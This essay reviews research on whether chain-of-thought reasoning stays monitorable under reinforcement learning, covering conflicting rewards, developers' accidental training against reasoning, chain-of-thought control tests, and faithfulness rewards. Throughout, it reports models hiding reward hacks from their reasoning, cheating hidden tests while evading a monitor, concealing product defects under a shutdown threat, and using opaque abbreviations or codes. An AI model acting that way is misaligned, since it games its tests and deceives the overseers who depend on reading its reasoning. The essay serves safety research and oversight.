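- The rewards are *independent* (the researchers call them orthogonal) if some text both earns the text reward and accurately describes the computation behind a good output. Their example is a reward for writing in capital letters, since a model can announce a plan to cheat in capitals.
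- The rewards are *in conflict* if no highly rewarded text can describe the computation that earns the outcome reward. The penalty for mentioning the note is of this kind.

The researchers predict that aligned rewards make reasoning easier to monitor, independent ones make no difference and conflicting ones make it harder. They tested this on two tasks. In one, the model planted a backdoor in a program, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to keep track of a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. Some tests used ordinary reinforcement learning, and others used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to rewards shown in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

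Monitorability collapsed with conflicting rewards and stayed high with the other two kinds. This supports the framework's most important prediction, although the framework also predicts that aligned rewards will improve monitorability, not just keep it high. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. The researchers attribute this to the models' strong default towards open reasoning, which only strong pressure can overcome. That default might explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the rewards favoured it.

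Outcome-only credit adds no text reward, so nothing conflicts with the outcome reward. Monte Carlo credit adds none either, because it only divides the outcome reward among the steps. A process reward model (PRM) always adds a text reward, and whether that reward conflicts with the outcome reward depends on the task. On the ordinary divisor question, a PRM that scores correctness is aligned with the outcome reward, at least until the policy learns to exploit it. When the answer is leaked, the same PRM conflicts with the outcome reward, because copying is now the surest way to earn the outcome reward but a sentence saying the answer was copied scores badly.

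This makes the framework hard to use, because a developer can classify a PRM before training only by knowing which shortcuts the task allows, and a developer who knew about the leaked answer would delete it. The framework is more useful when the conflict is obvious from the text reward, as with a strict length limit or a penalty for mentioning a particular subject. DeepSeek's safety score for R1, which covered the reasoning as well as the answer, is an intermediate case because it conflicts with the other rewards only on tasks where reasoning that looks unsafe helps the model earn them.

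### What Google and Anthropic disclosed

Most experiments on obfuscation use models that researchers have set up for the purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evidence from a developer's own training, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward could depend on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.

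If the 26% is the increase in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly stated ones fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the extra silent hacks added to the total rather than replacing stated ones. Hacking-related words fell much more than stated hacks did, which is a little odd. Perhaps the model still stated most of its hacks but in fewer words, or perhaps it stopped discussing hacks that it considered and rejected.

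In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that exposing the reasoning to the reward mattered. The original run was small and Google did not design it as an experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to a production model. At the end of that run, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning. A monitor would have kept catching hacks, which could have misled the developer into thinking the monitor was catching nearly all of them.

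Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward while training production models. A technical error affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this. These details come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

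Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's processes, which it argues the company should have reworked after the first error. It warns that similar mistakes could be disastrous with more dangerous models, especially once AI systems do much of the development work. It also thinks the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. Later models might inherit the problem if Anthropic trains them on these models' reasoning.

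Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. With 8% of inputs affected, an inspector who knew what to look for would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing the error. For the earlier error, the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning while keeping the rest of the response the same, then checking whether the reward changes.

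That check would also help establish how much harm was done. A reward function that receives the reasoning may still ignore it, for example if a program checks only the final state of a spreadsheet. Even if the reward depends on the reasoning, the DeepMind framework predicts obfuscation only where the two rewards conflict. The 8% figure therefore measures exposure, which could have had a large effect or hardly any.

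Anthropic's account makes the problem sound more contained. A commenter on Redwood's article quotes the company as saying it occurred in graphical interface use, office tasks and "a small set of STEM environments". Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority, and that the incidents may not be representative of the company's safety work. It also praises Anthropic for reporting them. But a low priority doesn't explain why the exposure went unnoticed across several models, so the criticism of the company's processes seems fair.

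The claim that these accidents made the models less open is weaker, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt doesn't think they were the main cause. He guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. The pressure to leave reasoning out may come mostly from rewards on the output. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its answer, and sometimes thinks in the answer, so training that improves how answers look may also change the reasoning. Examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning might also have taught it to leave things out. If Greenblatt is right, hiding the chain of thought from the reward function is not enough to protect it. The damage may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training can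 restore some monitorability.

### Whether a model can hide reasoning it has to write down

The penalty for mentioning the note fails because the model can use the note silently. Many dangerous plans might be too complicated to carry out without writing them down, and a penalty for writing them down should then make the model give them up. This argument relies on what Korbak and colleagues call the externalized reasoning property. It holds that transformers need the chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, and that people can by default understand what they write there. They distinguish the *necessity* of reasoning in text from a *propensity* to do so. Greenblatt suspects that training against the chain of thought mostly affects propensity, making a model less inclined to write down what it doesn't need to, without making it much better at thinking silently. If so, a monitor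 would stop detecting misbehaviour that needs little reasoning well before it stopped detecting misbehaviour that needs a lot.

Several results fit the argument. The DeepMind researchers found conflicting rewards hard to optimize, as one would expect if the model needs the text that the reward discourages. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested disguised hints and found that a monitor could catch a shortcut when the model had to write out several operations to use it, but not when the model could copy it directly.

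The last result also shows the main gap in the argument, which is that bad behaviour needn't be difficult. Copying 91 takes no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, do require long reasoning. But they treat this as an open question and expect exceptions as people routinely trust models with higher-stakes tasks. An agent with access to a company's payment system might do serious damage without much planning.

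In the coin-flip task, the DeepMind researchers penalized long chains of thought even though the model had to keep written track of the coins. The model still wrote down what it needed, but in abbreviations that left a reader unable to tell what it was reasoning about. A model that needs written reasoning to do a task will therefore keep the information in its text, but not necessarily in a legible form. Legibility can also decline through language drift when nothing rewards the text.

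Even where the argument holds, it depends on how much a model can do without writing, and this is increasing. OpenAI's November study found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model underneath them has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

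A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity should plausibly go with better silent reasoning, because people often write down conclusions without the working. To predict the 91 in "The sum of the divisors of 36 is 91", a model has to work it out with no written steps, so pretraining rewards it for doing the calculation internally.

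draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on all frontier developers to publish how the two measures are related in their models. This is awkward, because lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining. A developer can decide not to reward the reasoning text, but it can hardly decide not to build better base models.

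Changes in architecture could weaken the argument more directly. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one without being written. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This would be expected if Astra does more of its reasoning internally, but the decrease could have other causes.

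The trend extends beyond one company. In its tests of unreleased frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May.

### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower control of the reasoning?

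A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately because it knows that someone is watching. To do that, it needs some control over what it writes while it thinks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence.

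The 13 models in the study followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing, but didn't correct themselves. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also searched for prompts that would give the models more control over their reasoning, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of instruction. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. One open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during its training on mathematics.

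OpenAI's November study, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning can increase control of the chain of thought. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training involves, and there are two good reasons to think it does.

One is the length of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes chains of thought much longer, and the model has to follow an instruction like "use only lowercase letters" throughout. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of obeying it in each sentence, independently of the others. It will then comply fully in 82% of chains with 20 sentences (0.99²⁰) but in only 5% of chains with 300 (0.99³⁰⁰), even though its control over a single sentence is the same. This could explain some of the drop that OpenAI measured in March.

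The other factor is which behaviour earns credit. When training rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, a model gains nothing by following instructions about its reasoning, so it may stop doing so. Training that includes such instructions could have the opposite effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models on one set of these instructions and tested them on another set from OpenAI. Compliance rose by 5.9% on average, or by 5.0% excluding a type of instruction that appears in both sets. This shows that models can be taught to control their reasoning and that the control carries over to new instructions, but ordinary reinforcement learning may not have the same effect, because METR fine-tuned the models on purpose-made examples.

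Low scores in March also don't mean that control will stay low. The AI Security Institute found that recent frontier models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. And OpenAI's range covers only the models it tested. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any model current in October, and that Gemini models in general have more than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet.

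Control of this kind differs from trained obfuscation. Tests of control measure whether a model can change its reasoning on request, whereas training can change what a model writes by default, even if the model cannot change it on request. Nobody asked the model in Google's small run to leave its hacks out of its reasoning. OpenAI similarly warned in March that low control does not guarantee monitorability, because direct pressure on the chain of thought could still reduce monitorability. The company has committed to not applying such pressure to its frontier reasoning models, and said it would report both control and monitorability when it releases new ones.

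### Measuring which reward favours a trait

Developers train models with many rewards at once, so if silent copying becomes more common, it may be hard to tell whether a text penalty, the outcome reward or something else is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they have checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope that measurements will let people test the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of the subject.

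Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, independently worked out some closely related mathematics. Let s(x,a) be a score for how strongly response a to prompt x shows a trait, such as 1 if it uses the note silently and 0 if not. The level of the trait, T, is the average of s over the responses the model writes. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω, whose average must be 1 because probabilities add up to 1. The change in the trait is then

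$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

A trait therefore spreads if the responses that show it tend to become more likely, even if the reward doesn't target the trait. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

A simplified case shows how such a formula can separate the effects of different rewards. Suppose an update changes the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward R is above or below average, so that ω = 1 + η(R − 𝔼[R]) for a small step size η. If the reward is the sum of an outcome reward and a text reward, the change in the trait splits in two:

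$$\Delta T=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{out}},s)+\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{text}},s)$$

Suppose the model works honestly in 40% of its attempts at the leaked-answer question, copies openly in 30% and copies silently in 30%, and the penalty for mentioning the note is 0.5. The table gives the covariances.

| Trait | Outcome reward | Penalty for mentioning the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −0.144 | +0.060 | −0.084 |
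| Open copying | +0.072 | −0.105 | −0.033 |
| Silent copying | +0.072 | +0.045 | +0.117 |

With a step size of 0.1, silent copying would rise from 30% to about 31.2% in one update. The outcome reward favours both kinds of copying equally. The penalty makes open copying less likely and both silent copying and honest work more likely, but the outcome reward reduces honest work by more than the penalty increases it.

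A much larger penalty would make honest work more common, but only until open copying had nearly disappeared. With hardly any responses left to penalize, the penalty's covariances would shrink towards zero, and the outcome reward would continue to favour silent copying over honest work. The decomposition thus suggests that the outcome reward needs fixing, and the simplest way to do that is to remove the note.

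In practice, updating a network to favour one response also changes the probabilities of many others. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured ω directly, by comparing the probability of each response before and after an update. They used GRPO to train a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and based the reward only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then tested whether the model would follow wrong suggestions.

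When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, the effect on its answers stayed near zero. (With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time.) The formula's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. So an error-free reward for correct answers taught the model to follow whatever suggestion was in the prompt. The model answered with a single letter, so the experiment can't show whether a model that reasons in text would acknowledge relying on the suggestions.

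Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and doesn't forecast where training will lead. It also needs a way to score the trait, which is the hard part in the case of obfuscation. Whether a response is in English can be read off the text, so its score never changes. But the same derivation of 91 might be honest work from one version of the model and a cover for copying from the next. For traits like this, the full Price equation has another term:

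$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here Δs is the change in the score of a response whose text stays the same. Silent copying could become more common entirely through this term, while the model writes the same derivations as before. To detect this, a researcher would have to run an experiment on each version of the model, such as putting a wrong number in the note.

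## Step rewards meant to make reasoning faithful

A penalty for mentioning the answer key teaches a model to use the key without saying so. An alternative is to reward honesty about the key, but that requires a measure of honesty that a training procedure can compute. Researchers have tried several measures, most of which score the chain of thought as a whole, and training then gives every token in it the same credit.

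### Rewarding admissions

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on prompts that contained an added influence, such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive, and rewarded them for disclosing it. Each influence pushes the model towards a particular response, called the target. A judge model first checks whether the final answer matches the target, without access to the reasoning. In a separate call, it reads only the reasoning and checks whether the model cites the influence as a reason and commits to the target. An output earns 4 if it passes both checks, −2 if it passes only one, and 0 if it passes neither.

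In the leaked-answer example, the influence is the note and the target is 91.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Copies 91 and says so | +4 |
| Copies 91 silently | −2 |
| Works out 91 honestly | −2 |
| Works out 91 honestly, then says the note settled it | +4 |
| Makes a slip, gives another answer and doesn't cite the note | 0 |

This reward favours open copying over both silent copying and honest work, and it rewards false admissions as well as true ones. The prompts that encourage deception have the same problem, since a deceptive answer with an open explanation scores 4 and an honest answer scores 0. A developer who used this reward would need something else to discourage the copying and deception themselves.

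Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, with three monitors that had played no part in training. Since a model would have given some of the target answers anyway, they calculated limits on how many of the answers that the influence really caused the monitor had caught. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the target answer with and without the influence, and let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If the monitor flags a share f of the target answers, the share r that it flags among those the influence caused satisfies

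$$\max\left\{0,\frac{f+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r\le\min\left\{1,\frac{f}{R}\right\}$$

With the leaked answer, p₁ is 1.00 and p₀ is 0.40, so R is 0.60. A monitor that flags 70% of the responses has therefore caught between half and all of the answers that the note changed. Guan and colleagues' score uses the upper limit, which can make a monitor look better than it is.

Reinforcement learning raised the scores based on both limits for every combination of model and monitor. The stricter score rose by 0.07 to 25 points out of 100, but some tasks became considerably harder to monitor. The test influences were of the same general kinds as those in training. Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to hide their reasoning.

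They also trained each model, without any reward, to imitate explanations it had written under extra instructions. For two of the three models, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues had used a related method called verbalization fine-tuning, which teaches a model to admit the influence of cues, before reward training begins. The admission isn't rewarded, so the model gains nothing by faking it. Outcome rewards are the same whether or not the model admits to copying, so they would discourage neither the admission nor the copying. According to Fu and colleagues, the tests of this method mostly used cues similar to those in training.

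### Matching admissions to measured influence

A false admission would earn less if the reward depended on whether the influence had really changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. The researchers inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts, and derived the reward from a correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. With a and b for the numbers of changed answers with and without a mention, and c and d for the same numbers among unchanged answers, the correlation is

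$$\varphi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose an insertion changes 40 answers out of 100, and the model mentions it in 30 of those cases and in 10 of the other 60. Then φ = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10)/2400 = 0.58. Mentioning every insertion wouldn't help, because the mentions would no longer distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones.

Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question sets the models hadn't trained on. As the example shows, scores like these still allow many omissions. Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. A Llama model trained only on random words improved somewhat at disclosing the influence of user opinions, but training on opinions didn't help it with random words, and a Qwen model showed no transfer in either direction. The researchers can't yet explain the difference. The weak transfer suggests that the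 models mostly learned to report one kind of influence and gained little general ability to notice what affects their answers.

This kind of reward can also teach a strong model not to mention a hint it used. Suppose a simple version rewards the model for mentioning the note when it changed the answer, and for not mentioning it when it didn't. In the leaked-answer example, the note changes the answer in 60% of attempts, so mentioning it usually earns the reward. If the model could get 91 unaided in 90% of attempts, the note would change only one answer in ten. The reward would then teach the model not to mention the note, even if it copied from it every time.

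### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar don't ask anyone to judge admissions. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is the conditional mutual information between the output O and the chain of thought Z, given the prompt X:

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o\mid x,z)}{\pi(o\mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if knowing the chain of thought doesn't help predict the output beyond what the prompt reveals. To estimate it, they sample n responses to the same prompt. They compare the probability of each output after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains in the group:

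$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Here |o_i| is the output's length. Suppose that, without the leak, four responses in ten contain a derivation that makes 91 certain, and the other six rule it out. The average probability of 91 is 0.40, so each correct derivation receives a reward of log₂(1/0.40) = 1.32 bits before division by length.

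The reward updates only the tokens of the chain of thought. Scores in the top quarter of a group all count the same, so training concentrates on the least informative chains. A separate constraint limits how much the model's output after a given chain of thought can change. Without it, the model could raise its score by giving familiar phrases new, private meanings.

Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models. Earlier training had made each model's reasoning harder to monitor. The first model had learned to write short chains of thought. A language model judge rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the shortening had lowered its average rating on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

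The second model had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to hide this from a monitor. The third, a customer-service agent, concealed product defects. It had read documents describing a monitor and a threat of shutdown, and had learned without any reward to keep the concealment out of its reasoning.

| Measure | Before | New reward alone | New reward with constraint |
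|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat the tests | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass every test | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor flags | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Agent denies a real defect | 55.6% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor flags | 39.5% | none to flag | 93.1% |

The abstract's claim of recovering "most or all of the lost monitorability" fits the customer-service agent better than the other two. After the constrained training, the monitor still missed most of the cheating programs, but far fewer programs cheated, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%.

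Most of that improvement came from a change in behaviour. Bakker and Anwar distinguish *revelation*, in which the model behaves the same way but its reasoning now exposes the behaviour, from *replacement*, in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. By swapping chains of thought between versions of the programming model, they found that it now wrote the kind of reasoning that had always led it to correct code. A developer can't count on this improvement, because it requires the original model to have honest behaviour to fall back on. As a side effect of using the reward alone, around 69% of the programs failed even the visible tests.

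They also trained models whose reasoning had not been degraded, and used Du and colleagues' resampling method to look for steps that affected the answer. On the science questions, the share of chains with at least one such step rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and a longer chain has more chances to contain such a step, so this is weak evidence that the reward makes the answer depend on the reasoning. The evidence that the reward helps monitors is better. On three sets of harmful requests, two language model monitors and a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity all became better at predicting whether the response would be safe.

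Once the model uses the note with the leaked answer every time, the reward does not distinguish between responses. The output is always 91, every chain of thought predicts it equally well, and every response earns log 1 = 0. While the model is still learning to use the note, a neat derivation and an open admission of using the note both make 91 certain, so they earn the same reward.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain part of this limitation. They prove that a chain of thought must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. Their theory covers properties that someone could read off the prompt and output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. It doesn't cover whether the model copied 91 or calculated it, because the prompt and output don't show that.

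### Sending the update through the reasoning

Jia and colleagues keep the ordinary outcome reward but change which parts of the computation the update can strengthen. They want information to flow from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the chain-of-thought positions contribute directly to the weight update. Another method prevents the answer from attending to the prompt during the update calculation.

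They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the hint and seldom mentioned it. All four of their methods made the model mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

In a second task, the model had to repair programs and could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. Every version learned to cheat. The ordinary model described generic debugging in its chain of thought and then submitted a table of answers. Models trained with three of the four methods usually wrote the table in their chain of thought too, where a monitor could find it. The fourth method, which blocked only the learning signal between answer and prompt, did not expose the cheating.

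In the best check, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow the hints, and accuracy without hints was the same as with ordinary training. But explicit admissions of using a hint stayed steady under CoT Gradient, while ordinary training made them rarer. That is encouraging because training had never rewarded the model for mentioning hints.

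The researchers also report that about 90% of the responses that followed a hint contained the hinted value, but this measure is too lenient to show honesty. "7 × 13 = 91" contains the leaked answer, so a false derivation would count as a mention. The method has the same flaw, because it encourages the model to carry 91 through the chain of thought, and the model can do that either by admitting it used the hint or by writing a neat derivation. It would discourage the odder case in which the reasoning arrives at 96 and the model answers 48.

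### Faithful to something other than the model

In some methods, "faithful" means agreement with a source or a good solution. The detector in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* flags content that the question and the earlier reasoning don't support. It could catch a silent correction, where the 13 in 7 × 13 has no visible origin, but it would not flag a sound derivation of 91 that the model never used.

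Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, compare each step with a reference solution. The name stands for Probabilistic Process Supervision, and the step reward is

$$r(z_i)=\max_t\big[\log\pi(s_t\mid q,p_i)-\log\pi(s_t\mid q,\tilde p_i)\big]$$

where q is the question, p_i is the reasoning up to step i, p̃_i is a masked version of that reasoning, and s_t is the reference solution from its t-th step onwards. A step scores well if the reasoning so far makes some remaining part of the reference solution more likely. This "path faithfulness" is closer to usefulness, because it measures progress towards a good solution.

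The model writes the reference solution itself. Given the question and the correct answer, it writes several solutions, and *P2S* keeps the one that makes the correct answer most likely. This deliberately creates nearly the same situation as the leaked-answer example. The derivation may be sound, but the model wrote it to fit an answer it already had, so matching it can't show how the model reasons without the answer.

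*P2S* combines the step scores into one number for the response, with more weight on later steps. In the version that also uses an outcome reward, the step scores count only if every response in the group fails. If any response gets 91 from the note, only the outcome reward counts, and it is the same for a response that admits using the note as for one that presents a derivation. Zhong and colleagues report better answers on reading-comprehension and medical questions. These results support using the method to improve accuracy, but they don't show whether it makes reasoning more honest.

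### A proposal to let a reviewer assign the credit

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal by a researcher at the company AE Studio, comes closest to giving credit for faithfulness step by step. The idea is still theoretical, with experiments planned. An assistant model solves a problem, and a check on the answer sets the reward. Separate reviewer models then read the chain of thought and discuss which steps contributed. Training either rewards only those steps or uses an edited chain of thought that explains why to skip the useless ones. The reviewers have no access to the assistant's internal activity. The author counts this as an advantage, because it should make honest reasoning pay:

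1. If the reasoning is faithful, the reviewers can tell which steps contributed, so the credit goes to the right steps.
2. If it isn't, the credit goes to the wrong steps and the model learns less.
3. Honest reasoning therefore becomes more common, because the model learns more from it.

The first premise looks doubtful, since Du and colleagues found that language models are poor at picking out the important steps from the text. The second premise fails in the case of the leaked answer. If the model copies the answer without saying so, the reviewers will credit the factoring, but their mistake doesn't hurt the model, because it still gets 91 next time.

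I think the third premise is the weakest.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever steps received credit. It doesn't compare honest and dishonest responses by how much the model later learned from them. That kind of selection would happen only if a developer trained several models and kept the one that learned fastest.

Training can favour impressive wording even when reviewers can't change the total reward. The author argues that, because the total is fixed, an assistant that tries to impress the reviewers only moves credit between its own steps. But suppose that, after factoring 36, the model has a 0.90 chance of success whether it writes "Let me double-check" or "The two sums multiply to give the total". If the reviewers find only the second sentence useful and divide a reward of 1 for success equally among three useful steps, the second sentence earns 0.30 on average and the first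 earns nothing. Training then makes the second sentence more common, although it helps no more than the first.

The author concedes that inventing a justification afterwards may be just as efficient for some problems, but doubts that a model could carry out a complex deception without real deliberation. The author also acknowledges the risk that a model might review itself just as well, which would bring the gains in ability without the pressure towards honesty.

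### Will models game any measure of faithfulness?

One objection to all these methods is that training on a measure teaches a model to score well on that measure. A model that can learn which phrases a step scorer rewards can presumably also learn to sound candid. If so, rewarding faithfulness would destroy the evidence that the chain of thought used to provide.

The objection is strongest against rewards that depend on a judge's reading of the text, as the false admissions in Fu and colleagues' scheme illustrate. A mutual information reward uses no judge that the model could flatter, and Bakker and Anwar argue that a model trained without monitors has no particular monitor to evade. After accounting for length, they also found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on request. But the model can still game the measure. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that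 it can exploit errors in the estimate, although a suitable constraint largely prevents this. The model's own probabilities also determine the score, so a code that only the model understands would score as well as plain English, and they found anecdotal signs of such codes.

More informative reasoning can also be less open. In one experiment, a model mentioned in 11.8% of its chains of thought that it might be in a test. After training with a weak constraint, the figure fell to 7.2%, and with the strongest constraint it rose to 28.1%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model suspected a test more often or had become more willing to say so.

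Measures that change the prompt and rerun the model are harder to fake, because the model has to predict its own behaviour. It can still satisfy them by changing that behaviour, for example by following every hint and saying so. The objection therefore means that a good score on the trained measure is poor evidence of honesty. It doesn't prove that these rewards make reasoning less honest, and several of the experiments found improvements on tests outside the reward. A developer who rewards admissions of the leaked answer should keep a different test out of training, such as changing the note to 90 and counting how many responses present a neat derivation of 90.
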